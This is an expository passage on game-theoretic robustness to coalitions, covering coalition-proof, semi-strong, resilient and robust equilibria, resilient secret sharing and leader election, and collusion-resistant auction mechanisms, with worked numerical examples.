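Bernheim and colleagues define their concept for players who randomise independently. Moreno and Wooders object that players who can talk before the game can also coordinate their random choices, so they apply the same test to correlated strategies. They show why this matters with a three-player version of matching pennies. If all three coins show the same face, players 1 and 2 each win a penny and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each lose a penny and player 3 wins two.

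In one Nash equilibrium, all three choose heads or tails at random, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. They would break even on average if they both chose heads, and neither would then want to switch. In the two other Nash equilibria, players 1 and 2 choose the same face and player 3 chooses the opposite one, so the pair can win by switching together. The game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium in the original sense. But if players 1 and 2 both choose the face shown by a coin toss that player 3 cannot see, while player 3 still chooses at random, everyone expects 0 and no coalition can gain.

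Allowing correlation can also remove equilibria. Suppose two firms are considering entering a market that has room for only one. A firm that enters alone gets 1 and its rival gets −1. If both enter, each gets −2, and if neither does, each gets 0. When each firm enters with probability 1/2, both expect −1/2, and this equilibrium is coalition-proof in the original sense. Now suppose the firms first announce what they intend to do, and each announces entry with probability 3/4. If exactly one announces entry, both act on the announcements. Otherwise they go back to entering with probability 1/2. Each firm then expects −5/16, which is better than −1/2, so the original equilibrium is no longer coalition-proof when the firms can talk.

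The timing of the coalition's plan also matters. Moreno and Wooders assume that the members agree on a deviation before they receive their instructions, while Einy and Peleg assume that they agree afterwards. In the game of chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 6 each. If only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose a go-between chooses each of the three results without a crash with probability 1/3, which gives each driver 5 on average. Before the instructions are given, both drivers would prefer to raise the chance that both swerve to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4, because each would then expect 5.25. Afterwards, a driver told to go straight expects 7, the highest possible payoff, so he refuses any change. The original arrangement is therefore coalition-proof for Einy and Peleg but not for Moreno and Wooders. In a protocol, Moreno and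 Wooders's assumption fits owners who change their software before a run, and Einy and Peleg's fits nodes that begin to collude halfway through.

#### A condition that guarantees existence

Moreno and Wooders also found a sufficient condition for a coalition-proof equilibrium to exist. It applies to the profiles that remain after repeatedly deleting every action that is strictly worse for a player than some other choice, possibly a random one, whatever the other players do. If one of these profiles is at least as good for every player as every other remaining profile, it is coalition-proof, with or without correlation.

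A deviation by two or more players cannot hold if it relies on a deleted action, because the member who must take that action would gain by doing something else. A self-enforcing group deviation can therefore lead only to other remaining profiles, and none of these is better for anybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection remains.

The condition does not help with the fair random choice. If the other agents make the protocol fail, an agent gets −χ whatever it does, so none of its strategies is strictly worse than another in every case, and none can be deleted. Every profile therefore remains, including one in which red always wins and one in which blue always wins, so no profile is best for everybody.

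### Semi-strong equilibrium

In 2005, Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz proposed a simpler test, which Geffner and Tennenholtz adopt. A group's deviation counts as a threat if every member gains and the members' new strategies form a Nash equilibrium among themselves while the outsiders keep to the profile. In the notation of the previous section, σ is a semi-strong equilibrium if, for every coalition C and every joint strategy τ_C, some member i satisfies one of two conditions:

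u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ), so that i does not gain from the deviation, or

u_i(τ'_i, τ_C∖i, σ_−C) > u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) for some strategy τ'_i, so that i would gain still more by betraying the others.

The pirates' cooperation passes this test once they can betray, because in any plan that benefits both members of a pair, one of them would gain by changing his own strategy.

The two tests agree for coalitions of one or two players but can differ for larger ones, because two members of a group of three may break the group's agreement. Suppose the players in the game of choosing partners can also walk away, and that everybody gets 1 if any of them does. The profile in which all three walk away is coalition-proof. No single player or pair can change the result, and the only Nash equilibrium that all three prefer is the random one, worth 1.2 each, which any two would abandon to name each other. The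 profile is not semi-strong, because the random choice is a Nash equilibrium and the semi-strong test does not take into account that a pair would then abandon it. Every strong equilibrium is semi-strong and every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, but neither converse holds.

#### Adding actions that invite betrayal

Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong by adding actions to the game, as long as the payoffs are bounded. If the equilibrium involves no random choices, it is enough to give each player one extra action, reporting the others. If only one player reports, and another player has in fact deviated, the reporter gets more than the highest payoff in the original game. Players who deviated get less than the lowest payoff, and so does anyone who makes a false report. Any coalition that profits from a deviation then has a member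 who would profit more by reporting it.

Reporting is harder when the equilibrium is random. Suppose n players choose 0 or 1 and get a payoff of 1 if at least half of them made the same choice. Everybody tossing a coin is a Nash equilibrium, but two players who agree on 0 both raise their chances of getting the payoff, and nobody can prove from a single 0 that they colluded. Letting players bet on one another's actions solves this. A player who guesses correctly gains a reward at the expense of the player whose action was guessed, and a player who guesses wrong is penalised. Colluders who coordinate their choices can predict each other's actions. Geffner and Tennenholtz set the rewards and penalties so that some member always gains by betting on a partner or by changing strategy to avoid a partner's bet.

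Replacing a trusted go-between usually takes several times as many players as the largest coalition. With the added actions, four players are enough if messages arrive within a known time, and five if they do not, whatever the size of the coalition. However, the guarantee is only semi-strong, and the designer must be able to attach rewards and penalties to the new actions. Nobody uses these actions in equilibrium, so the designer never has to deliver the rewards or penalties. The first version of the paper, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, suggests that the designer could merely pretend that the actions exist, though a coalition that doubted this could test it by deviating.

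### Reactions from outside the coalition

The recursive definition tests an agreement only against further deviations by groups inside the coalition. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, objects that an outsider may react too. In one of his examples, three players start from a Nash equilibrium with payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 can move together to payoffs of 3, 3 and 0, and neither would then want to change again, so the starting point is not coalition-proof. But player 3 would respond by switching strategy, which changes the payoffs to 1, 4 and 1. If player 1 foresees this, he will not join, so the original equilibrium is more stable than the definition implies.

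Xue also objects that the players are short-sighted, using an example by Chwe. Players 1 and 2 get 2 each and could move together to 3 each. The definition rules this out because player 1 would then deviate again, although his new move would raise both their payoffs to 4. But player 2 could then move alone from 4 to 5 and leave player 1 with nothing, which weakens the example. In Xue's own concept, any coalition may object openly to a proposed profile, any other coalition may object to the result, and everyone looks ahead to the final agreement. His concept suits open negotiations better than secret collusion, where outsiders learn of the deal too late to respond.

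### Coalitions that can bind themselves

A more serious problem for network protocols is that a coalition may have other ways to hold together. In the pirates' game, betrayal raises a pirate's payoff from 150 to 300. If each of the two conspirators deposits 160 coins with somebody who will keep a traitor's deposit, neither gains by betraying, and the plan to rob the third pirate works again. Fligler's contracts use forfeits to sustain cooperation among all players, but forfeits can sustain a conspiracy just as well. A threat of later revenge has the same effect if it would cost the traitor more than 150. And if one person controls two of the pirates, he has nobody to betray, and he gets 300 coins if both defect and 200 if they cooperate.

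Two colluding nodes could also hold each other to an agreement by checking each other's source code. Geffner and Tennenholtz describe earlier work by Tennenholtz in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Suppose a program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 0.6. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 0.2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game between programs, although the players sign no contract and play only once.

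Bernheim and colleagues limited their concept to players who can talk but cannot commit themselves. This is a reasonable model of rival firms that cannot enforce an illegal price agreement, and Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied it to competition between a few large firms and to their attempts to keep new ones out. The concept is harder to justify outside this setting. In an open network, the designer usually doesn't know whether two nodes have different owners, or whether the owners have a contract. Relying on conspirators to cheat each other is then risky, and Aumann's condition is safer because it does not assume they will.

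### "Coalition-proof" does not mean "k-strong"

Writers on protocols sometimes use "coalition-proof" loosely for a system in which no group up to a certain size can profit, which is closer to the meaning of k-strong. The difference is easy to miss even in technical work. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, treat t-strong and coalition-proof equilibrium as separate notions in their results, but their introduction describes coalition-proofness as stability against coordinated action by groups of any size, which fits strong equilibrium better. They also write that the concept limits private communication, whereas Bernheim and colleagues assume that players can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements.

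A k-strong equilibrium must withstand every deviation by a coalition of at most k agents, even one that its members would not stick to. A coalition-proof equilibrium must withstand deviations by coalitions of any size, but only those that would hold. Neither property implies the other. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof but not 2-strong. The leader-election protocol in which nobody does anything is (n − 1)-strong but not coalition-proof. All n agents would gain by agreeing on a leader, and no smaller group could then do better, because changing the leader would again need everyone's agreement.

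## Resilient equilibrium: not even one member may gain

Coalition-proof equilibrium protects against only some of the deviations that strong equilibrium rules out, but protocol designers usually want more protection than strong equilibrium offers. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues proposed treating a deviation as a threat if it makes even one member of the coalition better off, whatever happens to the others.

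### The condition and the reasons for it

In the notation used for strong equilibrium, a profile σ is k-resilient if:

for every coalition C with 1 ≤ |C| ≤ k, every joint strategy τ_C and every member i of C, u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ).

A t-strong equilibrium requires only that at least one member of a deviating coalition does not gain, while a k-resilient equilibrium requires that no member gains. Every k-resilient profile is therefore k-strong, and for k = 1 both conditions are equivalent to Nash equilibrium.

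Suppose two players get 1 each if both follow a protocol, and nothing if only one deviates. If both deviate, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets nothing. Following the protocol is 2-strong, because player 2 would lose by joining the deviation, but it is not 2-resilient, because player 1 would gain. For the same reason, if a trick in the fair random choice favours red but needs a blue agent's help, it breaks a resilient equilibrium but not a t-strong one.

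Abraham and colleagues justify the stricter condition on the grounds that one player may hijack, threaten or pay others. They concede that if the model included the threats and payments, every member of such a coalition would be better off. Resilience is thus partly a way for the designer to avoid modelling these threats and payments. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) adds the case of one person with several devices, such as a laptop and a phone.

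The condition fits hijacking better than bribery. If a deviation raises one member's payoff by 0.1 and lowers another's by 10, no payment between them could make it worthwhile for both, yet an equilibrium that allows it is not 2-resilient. A hijacker would still deviate, because he does not care what the captured node loses.

Abraham and colleagues also chose the strict condition because they wanted to prove that good protocols exist, and a protocol that meets a strict condition also meets the weaker ones. Impossibility results carry over only in the other direction, so a proof that no k-resilient protocol exists leaves open whether a k-strong one does.

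Resilience against all n players is almost never possible, because it requires every player to get their highest possible payoff in the game. In leader election, no protocol can achieve it if each agent wants to lead. Abraham and colleagues require at most (n − 1)-resilience, which they call strong resilience. A strongly resilient protocol can still be useless, since the leader-election protocol in which nobody does anything is also (n − 1)-resilient. They therefore separately require that the protocol work when everyone follows it.

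### Players who behave unpredictably

A designer who relies on resilience assumes that they know what the players want. Abraham and colleagues doubt that designers know this in large systems, and give file-sharing networks as an example. Sharing files takes up bandwidth, risks a lawsuit and does not help a user get files from others, so it seems that no rational user should share. Some people share anyway. On the Gnutella network, almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of sharing machines provided nearly half of the responses. Users may also have faulty computers or be irrational.

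A profile is t-immune if such players cannot hurt the rest. For every set T of at most t players, every joint strategy τ_T and every player i outside T:

u_i(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ u_i(σ).

Resilience limits what deviators can gain, while immunity limits what the other players can lose. In Halpern's game, everyone gets 1 if all players pick 0, but if a single player picks 1, everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking 0 is therefore 1-resilient but not 1-immune.

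A (k, t)-robust profile combines the two. No coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off, even while up to t other players act arbitrarily. Abraham and colleagues also describe a t-immune profile as (0, t)-robust, but their formula for robustness restricts only the payoffs of coalition members, so it rules out nothing when k = 0, and immunity is best read as a separate requirement. Brenguier requires k-resilience and t-immunity as separate conditions, which is simpler but weaker, because a rational coalition might gain nothing while everyone else follows the protocol, yet profit once a faulty machine leaks a password.

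Brenguier's example is a server that sends files to clients and keeps a table with two places. In one version of the program, the server looks at the second place only when the first is empty. A client can then reconnect as soon as it has its file and take the first place again, so it never waits and the other client gets nothing. No way of using this program is 1-resilient or 1-immune. A better version serves both places in turn and refuses to give the second place to a client that already has the first.

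Finding robust equilibria is hard in general. Brenguier studied games that go on forever, with payoffs averaged over time, and showed that no algorithm can decide whether a robust equilibrium exists if players may both randomise and remember the past. Without randomisation an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

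### Sharing a secret among selfish players

The first protocol that Abraham and colleagues prove resilient is for secret sharing. The owner of a secret gives each of n people a share, so that any q of them can recover the secret but fewer than q learn nothing about it. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value at 0 of a random polynomial of degree q − 1, and person i's share is the value at i. With q = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

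The difficulty comes when the people want to recover the secret. Suppose q = n, so that they need every share, and all are supposed to send their shares to each other at the same moment. Someone who sends nothing still receives the other shares, and is then the only one to learn the secret. Anyone who wants that outcome will send nothing, and even those who don't care gain nothing by sending. Halpern and Teague had found a randomised solution for three or more players in 2004, but it did not cover coalitions.

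#### Real and dummy rounds

Abraham and colleagues first describe a version with a mediator, a trusted go-between. The secret is a number other than 0, and everyone knows this. The mediator collects the original shares, which the owner has signed to prevent forgery, and then repeats the following steps:

1. The mediator secretly makes the round real with probability α and a dummy with probability 1 − α.
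2. It draws a new random polynomial, whose value at 0 is the secret in a real round and 0 in a dummy round, and privately sends each player one point on it.
3. The players send these points to each other and work out the value at 0.
4. If the value is not 0, it is the secret and they stop. If it is 0, they go on to another round. If somebody has failed to send a point, the others stop for good.

A coalition with fewer than q points cannot tell which kind of round it is in. Suppose there are two players, q = 2, the secret is 5, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. In a real round the line might be 5 + 5x, so player 1 receives 3 (the remainder of 10) and player 2 receives 1 (the remainder of 15). In a dummy round the line might be 3x, so player 1 again receives 3 and player 2 receives 6. Player 1 is equally likely to receive each of the seven possible values in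 both kinds of round, so he learns nothing from the 3. He finds out whether the round was real only after the time for sending his own point has passed.

#### How often a round can be real

Let u(N) be a player's payoff if everyone learns the secret, u(∅) the payoff if nobody does, and m the best payoff the player could get under any circumstances, for example by being the only one to learn it. A player who keeps quiet gets at most m if the round is real. If it is a dummy, the others stop and he gets u(∅). His expected payoff is therefore at most αm + (1 − α)u(∅), compared with u(N) for following the protocol. Keeping quiet does not pay if

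α ≤ (u(N) − u(∅)) / (m − u(∅)).

The designer has to choose an α that meets this condition for every player.

The more valuable it is to be the only one who knows the secret, the longer the protocol takes. The expected number of rounds is 1/α. With u(N) = 1 and u(∅) = 0, α can be at most 1/2 if m = 2, so the players need at least two rounds on average. If m = 10, α can be at most 1/10, and they need at least ten. The chance that they still don't have the secret after 20 rounds is about one in a million with α = 1/2 and 12 per cent with α = 1/10.

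Sending a false point does not help either. A coalition can alter its points without changing the value at 0, but this does not affect the result. If it sends any other false points, the other players either detect the lie or compute a wrong secret, and in both cases they stop. The liars learn the secret only if the round was real, so the same bound applies. If recovering the secret takes all n shares, the protocol is (n − 1)-resilient.

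The number of rounds cannot have a fixed maximum, because if everybody knew which round was the last, the threat to stop afterwards would be empty. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a fixed time limit works, under a standard that also excludes strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another. They also concluded that two players could not share a secret in this way. Abraham and colleagues point out that their argument depends on a player knowing when he is sending a useful share, and here he does not.

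The protocol's weak point is that the designer has to know the payoffs. If she assumes m = 2 and sets α to 1/2 when m is really 10, a player who keeps quiet expects up to 5 instead of 1. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem for coalitions of fewer than a third of the players. If the number of shares needed is low enough, the honest players can use an error-correcting code to recover the secret whatever the coalition sends. The designer can then set α to 1/2 without knowing the payoffs, and the players need two rounds on average. For coalitions of up to half the players, the mediator can hand out extra numbers that expose false points. This also takes two rounds on average, but the payoffs determine how small the chance of an undetected lie has to be.

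#### Doing without the mediator

The players can replace the mediator by using secure multiparty computation, which lets people jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs. Each player contributes random bits, and the combination of all the bits decides whether the round is real, so a coalition that lacks even one player doesn't know whether it is. This requires cryptography only if the coalition has at least half the players. In that case, the guarantee allows for a small gain (ε-k-resilience), because somebody might break the encryption.

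The same method extends to other joint calculations, such as two millionaires finding out who is richer without disclosing their wealth, or rival companies computing statistics from their combined data. It works only if the players would give honest inputs to a trusted mediator. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that this condition fails for parity, where each player holds a 0 or a 1 and the players want to know whether the total is odd. A player who lies about his number makes everyone else's answer wrong, and can get the right answer himself by reversing the one he receives.

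### Replacing a mediator by conversation

Abraham and colleagues generalised the method from secret sharing to other games that have a (k, t)-robust equilibrium with a mediator. Their thresholds depend partly on whether there is a punishment strategy, a way for the remaining players to leave every member of a coalition worse off than in equilibrium. In secret sharing, the punishment is to stop sending. Setting t = 0 in these thresholds gives the earlier limits for 100 players. For a synchronous network, where each round's messages all arrive before the next round begins, the table gives the requirements and the largest coalition that 100 players could withstand.

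| What is available | Requirement | Largest k with t = 0 | Largest k with t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | n > 3k + 3t | 33 | 23 |
| Punishment strategy, known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 49 | 34 |
| Cryptography, known payoffs, small gains tolerated | n > 2k + 2t | 49 | 39 |
| Cryptography, punishment strategy, known payoffs, small gains tolerated | n > k + 2t | 99 | 79 |

A punishment strategy lowers the requirement for each rational colluder but not for each unpredictable player, because threats work only on players who care about the consequences. The 2006 paper proved that the thresholds are sufficient but only conjectured that they are necessary. The sketched argument for the first row uses a game that amounts to Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting machines to agree when some of them may send arbitrary messages. Without cryptography, this is impossible once a third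 of the machines are faulty. In 2007 Abraham and colleagues published tight lower bounds and showed that three players cannot in general replace a mediator within a fixed number of rounds, even if only single deviations matter. With n = 3 and k = 1, the first requirement fails and the second is met, so the players need a punishment strategy and a protocol with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Four players always meet the first requirement for k = 1.

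Conversation becomes harder when messages may take any length of time, because a player cannot tell a slow message from one that somebody is withholding. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2019) shows that n > 4k + 4t is then enough. With 100 players and nobody unpredictable, that means coalitions of up to 24 instead of 33. If the players accept a small error, n > 3k + 3t is enough again. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern) proves that n > 4k + 4t is necessary without such an error.

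Punishment still helps on such networks, but somebody has to carry it out when the conversation never ends. Abraham and colleagues let each player leave a will, with instructions for their move in the game if that happens. A player who waits in vain for a message can then leave instructions to punish. With wills and known payoffs, n > 3k + 4t is enough, or n > 2k + 3t if a small error is acceptable. In a network protocol there is often nobody to execute a will, and the game may assign a default move to anyone who has not acted. Punishment then helps only if the default move is itself a punishment.

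### Electing a leader against all but one

Leader election needs much less than these general thresholds on a synchronous network. In 2013 Abraham and colleagues published a protocol that is (n − 1)-resilient when every agent can reach every other directly. It works as follows:

1. Every agent sends its identifier to all the others.
2. Every agent sends everybody the full list of identifiers it has received. Anyone who sees two different lists stops, and no leader is elected.
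3. Every agent sends everybody a random number. The remainder of the sum after division by n picks the leader from the ordered list.

All agents send their numbers at the same moment, so a cheat cannot wait to see the others' numbers, as it could in the simple sum. If 999 of 1,000 agents collude, the last agent's random number still makes every remainder equally likely, whatever the others send. If several honest agents remain, a coalition could send them different numbers, but the honest agents would then usually disagree about the leader, and the election would fail. The proof assumes that no agent prefers failure to any leader and that payoffs depend only on who wins.

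The protocol also works on a ring, where each agent knows exactly when each message is due and stops if one is late. Two malicious agents could cut a ring in half and block every protocol, but rational agents have no reason to, because they also want a leader.

Agents on a ring must know how many of them there are. Otherwise an agent can invent neighbours and simulate their messages. In a ring of 10, an agent that invents 90 others controls 91 of 100 apparent agents, which raises its chance of winning from 10 to 91 per cent. *Cheating by Duplication* (2017) studies this kind of deception in more detail.

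On an asynchronous network with direct links between all agents, Abraham and colleagues use secret sharing to stop cheaters from waiting to see the other numbers before choosing their own. Each agent splits its random number into shares and distributes them, and nobody reveals anything until everyone has confirmed receiving all the shares. By the time a coalition could learn the other numbers, its own are fixed. This works for n > 2k, which matches the limit of half the agents.

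Abraham and colleagues show that an agent that detects cheating will carry out its threat to stop, even though stopping also deprives it of a leader, if it considers all failed elections equally bad. The agent can reasonably believe that the deviating agent has already given up on electing a leader. In that case the election has failed anyway, and stopping leaves it no worse off.

### The same property under the name "t-strong"

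Afek, Ginzberg and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Computing Building Blocks for Rational Agents*, turned the method into two reusable parts. One wakes up all the agents, and the other makes every agent commit to its own value before it learns the others' values. They also considered lazy agents, which prefer to send fewer messages. The wake-up stage in the earlier ring protocol does not withstand them, because a lazy agent can wait for another agent to do the work. Afek and colleagues require a wake-up message from every agent before anyone continues, so the protocol fails if a lazy agent doesn't send one.

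They state that their protocols reach an "(n − 1)-strong equilibrium" on synchronous networks, but their definition requires that no coalition can increase the expected payoff of "one or more agents" in it, which is resilience. Clementi and colleagues note in a footnote that the property is misnamed. Readers who take the term in Aumann's sense will underestimate the result.

For leader election, Yifrach and Mansour call a protocol k-resilient if it is k-strong for every possible set of preferences over leaders. This is the same as requiring that no member of a coalition can gain, whatever the preferences. If a coalition could make one member better off while leaving the others worse off, the same deviation would benefit all of them if they shared that member's preferences, so the protocol would not be k-strong for those preferences. The argument does not carry over to the fair random choice,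 where an agent's payoff depends on the colour it supports, because giving all the members the same colour would also change each colour's fair chance of winning.

Afek and colleagues' protocol for consensus on 0 or 1 is more fragile. The agents share their inputs and choose 1 if the number of ones is odd or if everybody has a 1, and 0 otherwise. With an even number of agents, a coalition of n − 1 can always force the outcome 1 by claiming that all its members have a 1. If the last agent has a 0, the number of ones is odd, and if it has a 1, everybody has a 1. Afek and colleagues repair this by electing a random leader whose input counts twice. *Consensus in Equilibrium* (2019) shows that a deterministic protocol for two values can be (n − 1)-resilient only if the number of agents is odd, and that no (n − 1)-resilient protocol exists for more than two possible inputs.

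### What crash faults do

All these leader-election protocols punish silence by letting the election fail. If a machine crashes at the wrong moment, this punishes innocent agents too, because everybody is left without a leader. An (n − 1)-resilient protocol may therefore not even be 1-immune. Afek and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols cannot tolerate a single crash.

If the protocol carries on without the silent agent, lazy agents have an incentive to pretend to have crashed. Afek and colleagues instead restart the protocol without the silent agent, using new random numbers, so an agent that drops out never learns the result from the run it took part in. They also assume that agents would rather know at least part of the output than none of it, which makes dropping out unattractive. The remaining agents complete the protocol after at most as many restarts as there are crashes.

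The repaired protocol is only a Nash equilibrium, and a coalition of two can break it. One member goes silent to avoid sending messages, while the other keeps participating and later tells it the result. With 1,000 agents, the largest coalition the guarantee covers drops from 999 to one. The damage is limited, because the remaining agents still elect a valid leader. The restarts also require inputs that the agents can redraw, so they work for leader election but not for consensus, where each agent's input is fixed. In consensus, if even one agent may crash, no fair equilibrium holds under every failure pattern.

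## Truthfulness when bidders collude and share the gains

Resilient equilibrium also rules out deviations that no bribe could make worthwhile for every member. Research on auctions uses a criterion that fits bribery better. A deviation counts as a threat if it raises the coalition's total payoff, because the members can then divide the money so that each is better off. This criterion lies between strong and resilient equilibrium in strictness, because if no member can gain, the total cannot rise, and if the total cannot rise, the members cannot all gain.

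### Mechanisms and truthful bids

A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns people's reports into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the reports are bids. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) studies bidders who each want one thing, such as a copy of a film, and either get it or don't. Bidder i has a private value v_i for it and submits a bid b_i. A winner pays a price p_i, which is at most b_i, and has a payoff of v_i − p_i. A loser pays nothing and has a payoff of 0.

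A mechanism is truthful if every bidder does best by bidding their true value, whatever the others bid. This is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium, where each strategy has to be best only if the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) argue in *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents* that truthfulness is desirable because bidders do not have to guess what others will do and the designer can predict their behaviour more easily.

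In the Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values the item at 10, Bob at 9 and Carol at 1. Ann wins and pays 9. Her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays, so she cannot gain by bidding less than 10. But Ann and Bob can gain together if Bob bids 1. Ann then pays 1, and her profit rises from 1 to 9. She can give Bob 4 and still be better off.

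Truthful auctions can fail even if colluders do not pay each other. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the Vickrey auction to several different goods. It picks the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, and charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the total value that the others get. Micali and Valiant (2008), in *Resilient Mechanisms For Truly Combinatorial Auctions*, repeat an example by Ausubel and Milgrom. Suppose bidder 1 wants only a vase, worth 1 to her, bidder 2 wants only a clock, worth 1 to him, and bidder 3 wants the two together, worth 100. If everyone is truthful, bidder 3 gets both goods and pays 2. But if bidders 1 and 2 each bid 100, they win with a total of 200. According to the bids, the others get a total value of 100 with or without bidder 1, so she pays nothing, and the same is true for bidder 2. Both are better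 off, so truthful bidding is not even a 2-strong equilibrium.

### Lotteries over truthful rules

When a mechanism makes random choices, truthfulness can mean two things. A mechanism is universally truthful if it is a lottery over deterministic mechanisms that are all truthful, so a bidder who knew the result of the lottery would still bid truthfully. It is truthful in expectation if truthful bidding gives each bidder the highest expected payoff.

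Suppose a seller faces one bidder, whose value is between 0 and 1. The seller draws a number uniformly at random from this range and sells if the bid is at least that number. If the winning bidder pays the number drawn, the mechanism is universally truthful, because the bid affects only whether the bidder accepts a fixed price. Suppose the winning bidder pays half their bid instead. A bid of b wins with probability b, so a bidder with value 0.8 has an expected gain of b(0.8 − b/2), which is largest at b = 0.8. This mechanism is truthful in expectation but not universally truthful, because a bidder with value 0.8 who knew that the number was 0.3 would bid 0.3 and pay 0.15 instead of 0.4.

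*Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (2016) points out that the guarantee of truthfulness in expectation applies only to bidders who care about their average profit and not about risk. In the example, a cautious bidder paying half the bid would bid more than 0.8, to win more often at a smaller profit. Universal truthfulness can be very restrictive, though. Archer and colleagues mention a problem of scheduling jobs on machines for which a mechanism that is truthful in expectation comes within a factor of 3 of the best schedule, while they knew of no universally truthful mechanism that came within any constant factor.

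Whether a mechanism is truthful in expectation depends on how a bidder's chance of winning varies with the bid. Keep the other bids constant and write x̄_i(b) for the probability that bidder i wins with a bid of b. The mechanism is truthful in expectation exactly if x̄_i never falls as b rises and the expected payment is

p̄_i(b) = b·x̄_i(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x̄_i(z) dz.

In the example, x̄(b) = b and the formula gives b²/2, which is the chance of winning times half the bid. Under the formula, a truthful bidder with value v has an expected payoff of ∫₀ᵛ x̄_i(z) dz, the area under the curve up to v.

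### Group strategyproofness

Before Goldberg and Hartline, the usual protection against collusion was group strategyproofness. A mechanism is group strategyproof if, for every coalition and whatever the outsiders bid, any joint misreport that makes some member better off makes another worse off. This resembles the "strictly strong" equilibrium of Liu and colleagues, which also excludes deviations that help one member and hurt none.

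Micali and Valiant object that the notion is meaningful only if colluders cannot pay each other. Goldberg and Hartline show how easily colluders who can pay each other may get around it, using a mechanism by Moulin and Shenker for sharing a fixed cost. The mechanism finds the largest k such that k bidders would each pay 1/k of the cost, sells to those k at that price, and turns the others away. Suppose producing a digital good costs $100 and there are 100 bidders. One values it at $0.99, 98 value it at $1, and the last values it at $100. If everyone is truthful, only 99 bidders would pay the $1 share needed to sell to all 100. Splitting the cost among 99 raises the share to about $1.01, which only the last bidder would pay. The mechanism therefore sells only to that bidder, who pays $100 and gains nothing.

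If the first bidder bids $1 instead of $0.99, all 100 bidders can share the cost at $1 each. The first bidder loses $0.01 and the last gains $99. The mechanism is group strategyproof, and the lie hurts one of the two colluders. But the last bidder can pay the first $1, which leaves both better off.

#### Lotteries can undo the protection

Group strategyproofness also behaves oddly when a mechanism is random. Goldberg and Hartline give an example with two bidders and as many copies of the item as they need:

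- In Auction 1, bidder 1 can buy at a price of 10. Bidder 2's price is 10 if bidder 1 bids at least 10, and 1 otherwise.
- Auction 2 is the same with the bidders' roles exchanged.
- In Auction 3, a fair coin decides whether to run Auction 1 or Auction 2.

Auction 1 is group strategyproof. Bidder 2 cannot influence bidder 1's price, and bidder 1 can lower bidder 2's price only by refusing to buy at 10, which gives up a profit if bidder 1 values the item above 10. (A bidder 1 who values it at exactly 10 loses nothing by refusing, so the rule should strictly count a bid of exactly 10 as a refusal.) Auction 2 is also group strategyproof.

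Suppose both bidders value the item at 11. If they bid truthfully in Auction 3, both pay 10 and each makes a profit of 1. If both bid 2, one is offered a price of 10 and doesn't buy, while the other buys at 1 and makes a profit of 10. The coin decides which bidder gets the low price, so each has an expected profit of 5. Both gain in expectation by lying, so Auction 3 is not group strategyproof, even though it is a lottery over two group strategyproof auctions, in each of which the lie hurts a different bidder.

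Even a group strategyproof auction can give almost no protection when colluders share their gains. Goldberg and Hartline change the Vickrey auction so that, with a small probability ε, the seller instead picks a bidder at random and offers them a random price. Anyone who bids below their value then risks missing a good offer, so every colluder who lowers the Vickrey price expects some loss. This makes the auction group strategyproof in expectation. But if ε is 1 per cent, Bob's expected loss from bidding 1 instead of 9 is less than 0.03, while Ann's profit still rises by almost 8, so she can easily compensate him.

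Even that protection is guaranteed only if the colluders do not randomise. If Ann and Bob both choose a bid at random between 1 and 2, each wins half the time, and the winner pays at most 2. Ignoring the rare random offers, Ann then expects a gain of at least 4 and Bob at least 3.5, compared with about 1 and 0 if they bid truthfully.

### Counting the total payoff

Goldberg and Hartline propose to judge a coalition by its total payoff instead. A mechanism is t-truthful in expectation if, for every coalition C of at most t bidders and all possible bids b_−C of the others,

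Σ_{i∈C} ū_i(v_C, b_−C) ≥ Σ_{i∈C} ū_i(b_C, b_−C) for every joint bid b_C,

where ū_i is bidder i's expected payoff and v_C is the list of the members' true values. A deterministic mechanism that meets this condition is t-truthful, and a randomised one is t-truthful if it is a lottery over deterministic t-truthful mechanisms.

Lotteries are not a problem here, because if none of the totals can rise, their average cannot rise either. Auction 1 fails the test because, when both bidders value the item at 11, bidder 1 can raise the pair's total profit from 2 to 10 by bidding 2.

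The main reason for using the total is that colluders can pay one another. Chen, Micali and Valiant, in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that colluders may have unequal bargaining power and split the proceeds unevenly, but that it is never rational for them to bring in less money than they could. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, argues that people who can coordinate a joint lie can probably also arrange a payment.

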